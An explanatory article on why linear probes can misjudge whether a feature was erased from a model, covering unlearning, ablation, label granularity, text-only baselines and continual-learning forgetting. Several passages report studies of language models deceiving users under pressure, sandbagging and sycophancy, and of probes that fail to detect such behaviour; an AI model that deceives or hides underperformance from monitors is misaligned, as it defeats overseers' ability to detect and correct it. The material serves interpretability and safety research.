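# Limits of linear probes for detecting feature loss after model intervention

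## What linear probes measure and what "erased" can mean

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activity, without changing the network, to find out whether that activity carries some property of the input. Researchers have used probes to look for parts of speech in language models and for signs that a model is about to deceive. They also use probes to study deliberate changes to a model, comparing the probe's accuracy before and after they delete a component, edit a stored fact or train away a dangerous skill. Often the model's behaviour changes but the probe's accuracy does not. How to interpret this result depends on what the probe measures and what it means to say that a feature was "erased".

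### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. At each position of the input (in a language model, each token, meaning a word or a piece of one) a layer computes a vector of numbers, the activation, which often has several thousand entries. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Neither block overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the stream after layer ℓ as

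h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h_0 represents the input token and the other terms are what the blocks have added. They leave out the normalisation steps. Since the layers add, whatever layer 3 writes is still there at layer 20 unless a later block happens to cancel it. The stream can therefore carry material for which the rest of the network has no further use.

Here, a feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in its activations. Networks often encode a feature as a direction, meaning that the activation has a larger component along some vector when the property is present. A linear probe can detect this kind of encoding.

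### Fitting and scoring a probe

Take a property with two values, y = 1 for present and y = 0 for absent. The researcher runs the model on labelled inputs, stores the activation h at one layer and position, and fits a logistic regression:

p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Fitting means choosing the weights w and the offset b that minimise the average cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], over the training examples. With thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred examples, a probe can match its training labels by luck. It must therefore be scored on test examples that were not used in the fitting.

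Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly. Its chance level depends on the mix of examples: if nine in ten lack the property, a probe that always answers "absent" scores 90%. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this problem. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, define it for a scoring function s as

AUROC = Pr[s(h₊) > s(h₋)] + ½ Pr[s(h₊) = s(h₋)],

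where h₊ comes at random from the positive cases and h₋ from the negative ones. The two draws are separate, so the ratio of positives to negatives drops out, and a score unrelated to the label has an expected AUROC of 0.5 whatever that ratio is.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A probe measures linear separability, or how well a flat boundary in activation space divides the classes. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probe's error on validation images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they probed, and the fall was almost perfectly steady. Deeper layers hold no more information about the image, since each layer computes its activation from the one before, but they put the information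 in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the same file. The dump contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help a person recognize a lion.

They also probed an untrained digit classifier. Its random layers alone cut the probe's test error from 8% to 2%, so a high probe score does not even show that the network learned the feature.

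### Four kinds of intervention

*Ablation* deletes a component, direction or subspace from a model's activations or weights. To remove a single direction, given by a unit vector ŵ, one subtracts the activation's component along it:

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies this formula to the residual stream just after a block writes to it. Afterwards, h′·ŵ is zero for every input, so a probe that uses only the ŵ direction returns a constant.

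*Weight editing* rewrites selected parameters. ROME and MEMIT, two methods that Barez and colleagues describe, edit the weight matrices that hold a particular factual association and are designed to leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. *Fine-tuning* continues ordinary training on new data. Developers use it to make models refuse harmful requests, but some researchers argue that it only adds a wrapper around capabilities the model still has. That would be suppression, in which the model still encodes the feature but the feature no longer affects the output.

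*Unlearning* is training that aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) describes the usual scheme, in which the training data are divided into a forget set and a retain set, and the ideal outcome is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Such a model is one kind of reference model, a comparison model known either to have the feature or never to have had it. Yong and colleagues train ten such retrained models, because they differ even when only the random seed changes.

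The location of an intervention matters as much as its type. If the intervention changes only layers 11 and above, a probe at layer 10 receives the same activations as before on the same inputs, so its score cannot change.

### Four claims in one word

Someone who reports that a feature "was erased" may be claiming any of the following:

1. The behaviour has gone: the output no longer depends on the feature.
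2. No linear reader finds the feature at one stated layer.
3. No reader of a stated class, such as small neural networks, finds it at any layer.
4. The model cannot recover it with brief retraining, or at least no faster than a model that never had it.

*LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for erasing concepts from activations, uses a condition called linear guardedness, under which no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function. It proves that this condition holds if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Guardedness in general is defined relative to a set of predictors, so the statement that "the information is gone" is incomplete unless it specifies that set.

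An invented example shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose one block of a language model stores in its weights which of several hundred fictional novelists come from France, and that their names don't indicate where they come from. When a name appears, the block writes z = +1 (France) or z = −1 (elsewhere) into one coordinate of the residual stream. The output layer reads that coordinate.

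If we set the output weights on the coordinate to zero, the model can no longer answer, but a linear probe still recovers z perfectly.

Now put the output weights back, and change the block instead, so that it writes two numbers, r and r·z, where r is +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin for each novelist. Both groups have the mean (0, 0), and logistic regression can do no better than ignore the activation. A reader that multiplies the two numbers gets r²z = z every time. (Even here, a boundary drawn by hand can sort three of the four possible points correctly. Guardedness concerns convex losses such as cross-entropy, and the error rate is not convex.)

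In the last case, we restore the original block but multiply everything it writes by a gain of zero. Nothing about France reaches the residual stream at any layer, and no probe, however complex, beats chance on novelists outside its training set. But the lookup table is still in the weights, so retraining on a handful of novelists only has to move the gain away from zero to bring back the answers for all the others too.

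Real models behave similarly. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked language models a question about a news item after several unlearning methods had been used to remove it. The correct answer was 2005. One treated model answered 2004, but a decoder trained on its activations three layers before the end produced 2005. The researchers also examined RMU, an unlearning method that shifts activations for hazardous material away from their usual values. Linear probes had suggested that RMU worked, but a probe trained to generate free text recovered much of the content.

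*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, instead ranks forgetting from behavioural suppression, through reduced influence on internal representations, to "true forgetting", where the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the data. Taken literally, this last definition concerns only behaviour, which makes it too weak. Yong and colleagues prove that a model can match a retrained model's output on every example in the dataset and still differ from it in its representations. For example, rotating the last activations and adjusting the output weights to compensate changes the representations without changing any output.

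### Readable information and used information

A probe shows that someone can read a feature from the activations. Whether the model uses the feature is a separate matter, and for the last layer a little algebra makes the difference plain. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, consider a model whose prediction is Wh, the final weight matrix times the activation. Split h into a part h∥ in the row space of W and a part h⊥ in its null space, where Wh⊥ = 0. Then

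Wh = Wh∥, whereas w·h = w·h∥ + w·h⊥.

The model's prediction depends only on h∥. The probe can use both parts, so its accuracy may come entirely from the part that doesn't affect the prediction.

In a language model, W has a row for every token in the vocabulary, usually far more rows than h has entries, so there may be no direction along which h can change without changing the scores. However, Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every token's score leaves the output probabilities unchanged. If moving along a direction v shifts all the scores almost equally, to within some small ε, then what the model encodes along v has almost no effect on the output probabilities. Assuming Gaussian noise, they show that the information reaching the output is at most ε² times the variance of the signal along v. Their lower bound on the information in the activation does not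 depend on ε. An unlearning method can therefore reduce the information that reaches the output to zero by adjusting the final weights, without removing any from the activation.

The same gap appears in experiments on models that nobody has tried to make forget anything. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer identified the correct answer with 0.739 accuracy, about 37 times chance, on trials where the model had answered incorrectly. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines how a model represents its conversation partner's expertise. A probe reads this best at layer 8, but changing the activation there does not affect the model's behaviour. Changes begin to affect behaviour only near layer 36. This result comes from one model and 28 base conversations, so the layer numbers may not generalise, but it suggests that the layer where a probe scores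 highest can be a poor place to look for what drives behaviour.

### What the probe itself has learned

A probe's success may also owe more to its own training than to the feature. The standard check is the control task from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of those tags at random and used it for every occurrence of the word. These labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

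| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear and MLP probes score about the same on the real task, but the MLP learns random labels almost as well as real ones, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. Even the linear probe gets 71.2% of the random labels right, because word identity is easy to read from the activations. Most interventions leave word identity intact, so a probe that relies on it will keep the same score after the intervention, whatever has happened to the feature.

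*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to these controls. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the best possible model for the task just memorises each word's tag. The objection seems fair, and the remedy is to design the control around the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that might succeed just by detecting an activation's position in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, where knowing the position no longer helps. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other.

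### Behaviour changed, probe unchanged

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, R1 (a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1) and QwQ. Both often affirmed a user's false belief when a system prompt told them to please the user, but answered correctly when asked neutrally. In one treatment, they trained each model to respond under this pressure as it had when asked neutrally. Deception on held-out questions fell from 50.4% to 2.5% on R1 and from 66.6% to 0.7% on QwQ, but ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive examples brought most of it back.

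Tang and Khanna then fitted logistic probes at every eighth layer to distinguish pressured prompts from neutral ones. The probes' accuracy was 0.99 before the treatment, and new probes fitted on the treated models scored between 0.93 and 0.99. These probes classify the context, not the deception, and Tang and Khanna could not get a usable probe for deception itself. When they used the same activations to predict which questions the untreated model would answer deceptively under pressure, the AUROC reached at most 0.68 on QwQ and 0.58 on R1. Although the context probes remained accurate, the activations had moved. At layer 56 of QwQ, the average position of the pressured prompts along the direction that had separated them from the neutral ones went from +176 to −171. A reader who saw only the probe accuracies would have little reason to suspect that the model had changed. The deception rates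 alone might well lead a reader to conclude that the model no longer encoded the pressure.

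## Choosing labels fine enough to register the loss

Tang and Khanna's context probes had labels for the system prompt, which the treatment left in place, but not for the model's response, which the treatment changed. A probe can detect the loss of a distinction only if its labels mark that distinction. Even with such labels, it may miss the loss if another cue in the activations predicts the same labels.

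### What a broad label leaves out

Let S be a fine label and C a coarse one that S determines, as an animal's breed determines its species. The mutual information I(S;H) is the average number of bits by which knowing the activation H reduces uncertainty about S. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(S,C;H) = I(C;H) + I(S;H|C).

Anyone who knows S already knows C, so the left side equals I(S;H), and

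I(S;H) = I(C;H) + I(S;H|C).

The information an activation H carries about the breed S equals the information it carries about the species C, plus any further information it carries about the breed once the species is known. A probe trained on C gives evidence only about I(C;H), so an edit can reduce I(S;H|C) to zero without changing that probe's score.

A hypothetical dataset has eight equally frequent breeds, four of dog and four of cat. Before the edit, each breed has its own point in activation space, with no noise, and a linear probe can tell all eight apart. The edit moves every breed to the mean of its species, leaving only two points.

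| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way accuracy (species) | 100% | 100% |
| Eight-way accuracy (breed) | 100% | 25% |
| I(C;H) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| I(S;H\|C) | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| I(S;H) | 3 bits | 1 bit |

After the edit, the eight-way probe still gets the species right but chooses among the four breeds at chance, so it scores 25%. The edit has removed two of the three bits, yet the two-way probe still scores 100%, whether or not it is refitted. A two-way probe fitted before the edit still works because when four points lie on one side of a flat boundary, their mean does too.

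The 25% can mislead too. Chance for eight breeds is 12.5%, so a reader might conclude that some information about breed survived within each species. None did. Scoring the probe on dogs alone, with only the four dog breeds to choose from, settles the matter, because there 25% is chance. (With real, noisy activations a probe can only bound the information. The entropy of S minus the probe's expected cross-entropy, both in bits, is a lower bound on I(S;H).)

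For some unlearning requests, a coarse label cannot show whether the unlearning worked. Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, imagine a car maker that retires one of its sedans and wants CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to unlearn it. The unlearned model should no longer recognise the sedan but still recognise a car. A probe for "car" would give the same score whether the unlearning had worked perfectly or done nothing.

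We can't safely assume that fine distinctions were either kept or lost. *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (2024) describes "class collapse", in which training on broad classes makes the subclasses within each class indistinguishable. Lower layers can keep subclass features that the final layer lacks. But *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) found much fine structure in the last layer of an image classifier. The researchers merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into five and trained a network using only the merged labels. They then grouped its last-layer activations into ten clusters and fitted a linear probe to the clusters. On the original ten-class test, this probe did about as well as one fitted to the true labels. A network may therefore keep distinctions that its training labels did not mark, or lose them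 at one layer and keep them at another. Telling these cases apart requires fine labels, preferably applied at several layers.

### Finding a concept that is absent

Finer labels do not help if the probe can predict them from something other than the lost feature. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) trained encoders to lack a concept and then probed for it. One task used sentence pairs from MultiNLI, and the model had to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first. Contradictions often contain words such as "never" or "nothing", so the researchers took the presence of a negation word as the concept. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa only on pairs without negation words, to get an encoder that did not represent the concept.

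They then varied how often the two labels agree in the probe's data. If y_m is 1 for a contradiction and −1 otherwise, and y_p is 1 for a negation word and −1 otherwise, the correlation strength is

κ = Pr(y_m = y_p),

which runs from 0.5 (no correlation) to 1 (the labels always agree). At κ = 0.5 the probe scored about 50%, the right answer for an absent concept. As κ increased, the accuracy rose in proportion. The arithmetic is simple. The encoder represents contradiction, and a probe that answers "negation" whenever it detects a contradiction is right in a fraction κ of cases, which means 60% at κ = 0.6 and 80% at κ = 0.8, without any access to negation. Where the encoder did represent the concept, the probe started at about 94.5% with no correlation and still improved as κ rose, so part of its later score came from the other feature.

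A probe can give weight to a correlated feature even when the concept itself is perfectly readable. Kumar and colleagues prove this for max-margin classifiers, which choose the flat boundary farthest from the nearest training examples. If the correlated feature sorts those nearest examples correctly, giving it a little weight moves them farther from the boundary, so the best boundary always gives it some. The proof assumes that the concept and the correlated feature occupy separate coordinates, which is rarely true of real activations. But the result matters beyond max-margin classifiers, because logistic regression on separable data converges to the same boundary if it trains for long enough.

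The same thing happens after an intervention. Adversarial removal trains an encoder to prevent a probe from predicting the concept. On MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at a level above 50% that was proportional to κ. Complete removal of negation would produce this result, because the encoder still represents contradiction. Partial removal could produce it too, and a separate measure showed that the final classifier still relied somewhat on negation.

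In a starker case from image models, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, fitted probes for 148 kinds of object to the activations of ResNet-50. For each object, they collected images without it that the probe had wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe to pick out these false positives. Although no images of the object were used to train the second probe, it detected the object with 74% accuracy on average, against 81% for the ordinary probe. A probe for horses can apparently achieve much of its accuracy by detecting pasture.

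They also replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones. The ordinary probe's accuracy fell from 0.829 to 0.551, where chance is 0.5. Some of that fall may come from how odd the pictures look with pasted backgrounds. However, a probe trained to match the outline of the object lost much less on the same pictures, falling from 0.633 to 0.590, though it also started lower and had less room to fall. Losing the original backgrounds therefore looks like the main cause of the ordinary probe's drop.

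### The prompt stays the same

When a language model loses a feature, the obvious thing for a probe to use instead is the text, since the researcher gives the edited model the same prompts as before. A probe that relies on words correlated with the label can stay accurate after almost any edit, much as a probe can learn Hewitt and Liang's control task from word identity. Tang and Khanna's results are consistent with this. At layer 8, the direction separating pressured from neutral prompts hardly changed during the treatment, and its cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.95 on R1 and 0.88 on QwQ.

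Models keep the words of a prompt, at least in some form. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) presents a method for recovering the exact prompt from a model's internal states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains the theorem behind such recovery, which is that under conditions GPT-2 meets, no two prompts produce the same last-layer activations across all positions. So in terms of mutual information, the full set of activations cannot lose anything that the prompt determines.

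*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes trained to identify the input token at each layer do not get steadily worse with depth. Their success can dip at layers where the words may still be shaping the representation. A probe that depends on words may therefore do well at one layer and poorly at another for reasons unrelated to the feature it is meant to detect.

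*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measures the dependence for probes meant to detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. In tests of this kind, the system prompt or the model's written reasoning may openly mention the behaviour. When the researchers filtered out such tokens, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. They also trained models that show the behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, the probes scored 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluations. Some of the gap may come from the models' different training, but 0.51 is very close to chance. If someone edited the sandbagging out of a model but left in place a system prompt that mentions it, a probe with an AUROC of 0.89 might well keep that score.

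*The Illusion of Intent* reports a larger fall. Its probes for malicious intent went from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. A probe with no signal would score 0.5. A score of 0.10 means that the probe ranks a benign prompt above a malicious one nine times in ten, so reversing its sign would give 0.90. Something in the activations still separated the two kinds of prompt, but in the opposite direction. The experiment shows that the probes depended on the removed words, but it is no evidence that the activations lack information about intent.

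A probe can predict a label from the layout of a text as well as from its words. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examined probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmark questions and failed on free-form prompts. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed a 14-billion-parameter model for the type of reasoning, using one benchmark each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. Accuracy was 100%, but it fell to chance after they subtracted the part of the activations that could be predicted from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length.

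That drop was inevitable, though, because each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark. The source and the label are therefore the same variable, and subtracting what the source predicts gives every class the same mean activation. By the theorem in *LEACE*, a linear probe then cannot predict the label better than a constant guess. Because the dataset confounds reasoning type with format, the result leaves open whether the model represents reasoning type.

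### Moral labels that single words do not settle

A better dataset can remove much of this ambiguity. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, studied how moral distinctions appear during the training of OLMo-2 1B, a small language model whose developers published its intermediate checkpoints. The standard dataset has 240 pairs of sentences that differ in one loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A classifier that uses only which words occur, without any activations, separates the two kinds of sentence with 0.86 accuracy.

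For the compositional dataset, Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 pairs of sentences that keep the verb and change one or two mild words. In one pair, someone lies to her parents to protect her brother or to humiliate him. In another, a judge accepts a gift to free an innocent prisoner or a guilty one. A blocklist of 47 words excluded terms like "murder" and "torture". With both sentences of each pair kept together in either the training or the test data, the word-only classifier now reached only 0.63. A drop to 0.5 was unlikely because the sentences in every pair still differ by at least one word.

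In each pair, the moral difference lies in the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three of these four types and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost no contrast words with the others. On the finished model, the probe's accuracy averaged 0.848, against 0.598 for the word-only classifier. The word-only classifier is weakest on the role pairs, at 0.57 even without transfer, but the probe transferred to them with an accuracy of 0.81.

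Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model gets moral valence from context. The transfer test rules out a probe that has memorised particular words, but not quite one that responds to how pleasant a word is. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" are more pleasant than "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty". A language model can represent what the pleasant words have in common, whereas a word-only classifier has to treat each word as unrelated to the rest. A baseline built on word embeddings, which place similar words near each other, would have been a harder test.

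The two datasets also gave different dates for the feature's arrival. Accuracy averaged over the 16 layers first reached 0.70 at step 1,000 of training on the standard pairs and at about step 5,000 on the compositional ones (between 4,000 and 7,000, depending on how the data were split). Reblitz-Richardson warns against making too much of the delay, because onset followed the word-only baseline in all four datasets of the study:

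| Dataset | Word-only accuracy | Onset (training step) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, one loaded word | 0.86 | 1,000 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 |
| Moral, compositional | 0.63 | about 5,000 |
| Grammaticality | 0.59 | 6,000 |

The results after onset matter more for judging a flat probe. The standard probe levelled off near 0.95 by step 4,000, but transfer between the compositional constructions kept improving until about step 9,000. Since the probe with standard labels did not detect this later improvement, it presumably would not detect its loss either.

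### Matching labels to the behaviour

The label should match the behaviour that changed. If an edited model's outputs no longer distinguish French novelists from others, the label to probe is the novelist's country, and a probe for "this is a novelist" is irrelevant. No label is fine enough for every purpose, since the information identity applies again at each level (a breed is a coarse label for individual dogs). The label only has to separate the cases that the model used to treat differently and now treats alike.

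Sometimes no probe with fine enough labels exists. Tang and Khanna could not get one for deception, so they say that they cannot tell from their activations whether a precursor of deception survived. Reporting this uncertainty is better than reporting a high score on an easy label.

The test set should then remove the probe's likely shortcuts. In the novelist example, this means testing on names absent from the probe's training data. *The Illusion of Intent* proposes pairs of benign and malicious prompts that share their vocabulary. When the inputs can't be rewritten, researchers can still score separately the examples where the suspected cue points to the wrong label, as Kumar and colleagues do. A probe that relied only on the cue would get all of these wrong, even if it scored 80% overall.

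Finally, the probe needs a text-only baseline, which is a classifier trained on the same labels without any activations. Such baselines can score high. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier using only words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.98 for jailbreaking, meaning attempts to get round a model's safety training. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted questions into six levels of difficulty, where chance is 16.7%. The probe got 90%, while word frequencies alone gave 73% and sentence embeddings 62%. The probe therefore beat the better baseline by 17 points, compared with 73 points over chance.

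Comparing a probe with a word-count classifier is a stricter test when the inputs have misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the kinds of capability that a request calls for. On ordinary requests, the probe was 94% accurate and a word-count classifier 83%. On 220 requests whose wording pointed to the wrong answer, their accuracies were 60% and 39%. The probe's lead grew from 11 to 21 points, which is good evidence that it detected more than word counts capture, but its accuracy fell by 34 points, so it also relied on surface cues.

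Subtracting one score from another can understate what the activations add. Suppose a label has four equally likely values, or two bits, and the text reveals one bit while the activations reveal only the other. Each leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the difference between them is zero, although the activations supply everything that the text lacks. *Conditional probing* (2021) avoids this by giving the baseline B to both classifiers:

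gain = L(B) − L(B, H),

where L is the lowest expected cross-entropy that a probe of the allowed kind can reach with those inputs. In the example the gain is one bit. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applies the same idea to continuous targets, where the gain is the increase in R² (the share of variance that the probe explains), and divides it by the room that the baseline leaves for improvement.

An intervention study should compare the gain before and after the edit. The prompts are the same both times, so L(B) cannot change, and any loss of the feature has to show up in L(B, H). If the gain was already close to zero before the edit, the probe added almost nothing to what the text alone could predict, so steady accuracy afterwards is no evidence that the feature survived.

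## Setting the value the probe should take if the feature were gone

A steady probe score is evidence that a feature survived only if losing the feature would have lowered the score. Suppose a probe's accuracy falls from 90% to 85% after an edit. If the probe would score 50% on a model that never had the feature, the edit removed about an eighth of what the probe could detect, but if it would score 84% on such a model, the edit removed about five-sixths.

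Let A₀ be the accuracy that the probe would reach without the feature, or the zero point. Then

share lost = (A_before − A_after) / (A_before − A₀).

The researcher measures the two accuracies in the numerator but has to choose A₀. Chance is the simplest choice, but it is usually too low. Because a probe is trained on labelled examples, it can often beat chance by using other information in the activations, as Alain and Bengio's probe did even on an untrained network.

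A random network with the same architecture is therefore a better zero point than chance, but it lacks everything the original model learned from other material. A checkpoint saved just before the model learned the feature has that knowledge only up to that point. A model retrained on all the data except those that teach the feature also has what the original model learned afterwards. This retrained model comes closest to what A₀ is supposed to represent, but it takes the most compute.

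### The dispute over forgotten tasks

The choice of value matters most visibly in continual learning, where researchers train one network on a sequence of tasks. Training on new tasks tends to sharply reduce the network's accuracy on old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Usually, all tasks share the network's main layers, and each task has its own final linear layer, or head.

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, argued that the damage is smaller than output accuracy suggests. If the entries of the last activation are shuffled and the heads are left alone, every head gets the wrong inputs and its accuracy collapses, although the activation contains the same information and a new head would work as well as the old one did. They therefore measured "representation forgetting" as the drop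 in accuracy from a probe fitted right after a task to a new probe fitted after later tasks.

Measured by probe accuracy, the networks forgot little. The researchers split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two tasks. Training on the second task cut output accuracy on the first from about 85% to 63.6%, but cut probe accuracy only from 85.8% to 80.1%. In a sequence of ten tasks made from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, output accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, while a probe fitted after the last task still scored 64.8%. The researchers concluded that in many standard cases representations "undergo minimal forgetting, without losing critical task information".

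Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, replied that this measure ignores how well the probe did before the network trained on the task. They propose *relative forgetting*:

rF = (r_{j,j} − r_{j+n,j}) / (r_{j,j} − r_{j−1,j}).

Here r_{i,j} is the accuracy on task j after training on task i, measured either at the output or with a refitted probe, and n is the number of tasks since task j. The measure is the share of the accuracy gained from training on task j that the network has since lost. It is 0 if the network has kept the whole gain and 1 if accuracy has fallen back to its level at the checkpoint before task j.

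The following numbers are invented for illustration, for a task with five classes:

| | Before the task | After the task | After later tasks | Drop | Relative forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 60% | 70% | 62% | 8 points | 8/10 = 80% |
| Output | 20% | 72% | 22% | 50 points | 50/52 = 96% |

The output lost six times as many percentage points as the probe, but both lost most of what they had gained from training on the task. Measured from chance (20%), the probe's drop would be only 8 points out of 50, or 16%.

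The two rows start so far apart because they measure different abilities. The untrained head is at chance because it has not been given any examples of the categories. The probe is fitted on such examples, and it can use features the network learned from earlier tasks to identify more photographs of the same kind.

### Nineteen tasks, and the same sequence with one left out

To measure the size of this effect, Hess and colleagues used MiniImageNet, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. They divided it into 20 tasks of five classes each (Split MiniImageNet), trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on 19 of the tasks in turn, and held out the last. They took no measures against forgetting, and repeated the experiment with five random divisions of the classes. In each test, the network chose only among the five classes of one task, because choosing among all the classes seen so far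 would have become harder with every task.

Probe accuracy on the sixth task rose well before the network was trained on that task, while output accuracy stayed at chance. Training on the task raised both, but both lost nearly all of that gain within a few more tasks. Later tasks followed the same pattern. For the first few tasks, however, the probe's relative forgetting levelled off after one or two further tasks, while the output's kept rising towards 1. This exception matters because most of the results Davari and colleagues present come from the first task in a sequence.

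The held-out task shows the problem with using a random network as the zero point. By the end of the sequence, probe accuracy on the task's five classes was 24.9 points higher in the trained network than in one with random weights. The network's training did not include these classes, so none of that difference can be memory of them.

Did the network remember the first tasks, or did later tasks teach it the same features again? To find out, Hess and colleagues trained further networks on the same sequence with one task left out. This is the exclusion baseline. If LP_{i,j} is the probe accuracy on task j after training on task i, and f⁻ʲ is the network that skipped task j, the difference is

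EXC_{i,j} = LP_{i,j}(f) − LP_{i,j}(f⁻ʲ).

A network that was not trained on a task cannot have learned anything from it, so a positive difference indicates something that the full network learned from that task and not from the others. For the first nine tasks, the difference was between 11.9 and 23.4 points right after the task and between 0.1 and 2.3 points at the end of the sequence. For the first task, it fell from 23.4 points to 0.1, with a standard error of 0.4. The probe could still separate the first task's classes because the full network had learned features from the later tasks that worked just as well.

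All nine final differences are positive, which could mean that a small part of the feature survived. But they come from the same full networks, so they are not nine independent tests, and Hess and colleagues consider the errors too large to tell whether any of it did.

The exclusion baseline can contradict relative forgetting. In the invented example, suppose a network trained without the task also ends at 62%. Then nothing specific to the task is left, although the formula implies that 20% of the gain remains. The checkpoint from before the task can't be used to measure what the network would have learned from later training anyway.

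A ratio is also unreliable when the gain is small. If a task adds only two points, an error of one point in the final accuracy shifts relative forgetting by 0.5. Hess and colleagues found that relative forgetting was unstable for Barlow Twins, a training method that uses no labels, because single tasks added little to probe accuracy. For a small gain, it is safer to report the difference in points, with its error.

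The main result has held up in other settings. Hess and colleagues saw the same trends on CIFAR-100, though sometimes weaker, and also when they replaced the linear probe with a nearest-neighbour classifier. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeated the probe experiment on CIFAR-100, where accuracy on the fifth task soon fell back to its level before training on that task. The same happened on the training images the network had memorised most strongly.

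### What remains of the first view

Davari and colleagues were right that output accuracy poorly reflects what the activations contain. A network whose features let a probe reach 64.8% accuracy is a much better starting point for relearning the first task than its output accuracy of 20.8% suggests, wherever those features came from. The losses were concentrated in the later layers. In the two-task experiment, probe accuracy at the first block rose slightly, from 63.5% to 64.6%.

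Some training methods do preserve task-specific features. With Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which trains the network on new tasks while holding it to its earlier outputs, the exclusion difference stayed above zero. The evidence is less clear for replay, in which the network trains again on stored examples of old tasks. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) found that a small store of examples keeps old classes linearly separable, whereas keeping the head accurate takes a far larger one. But when Hess and colleagues tested replay with 20 stored images per class, the exclusion baseline gave no clear sign of task-specific features. Some of the separability that replay seems to protect may come from features that the tasks share.

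Two papers show that the question is still open. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) used a linear map to realign a network's later features with its earlier ones. This restored all of the lost probe accuracy for LwF and most of it for the other training methods. Part of the apparent forgetting was therefore misalignment, and part was probably real loss. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) agrees with Davari and colleagues. It accepts that a successful probe alone doesn't show that task knowledge remains, and adds other tests, such as resetting the classifier and measuring how much performance recovers. However, a new classifier can use features from other tasks just as a probe can, so the reset test also needs an exclusion baseline.

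The two sides are partly answering different questions. The absolute drop indicates how useful the features still are for the old task. Comparison with the exclusion baseline indicates whether the features still contain anything learned from the old task, which is what matters for a claim of erasure.

### Retrained references in image unlearning

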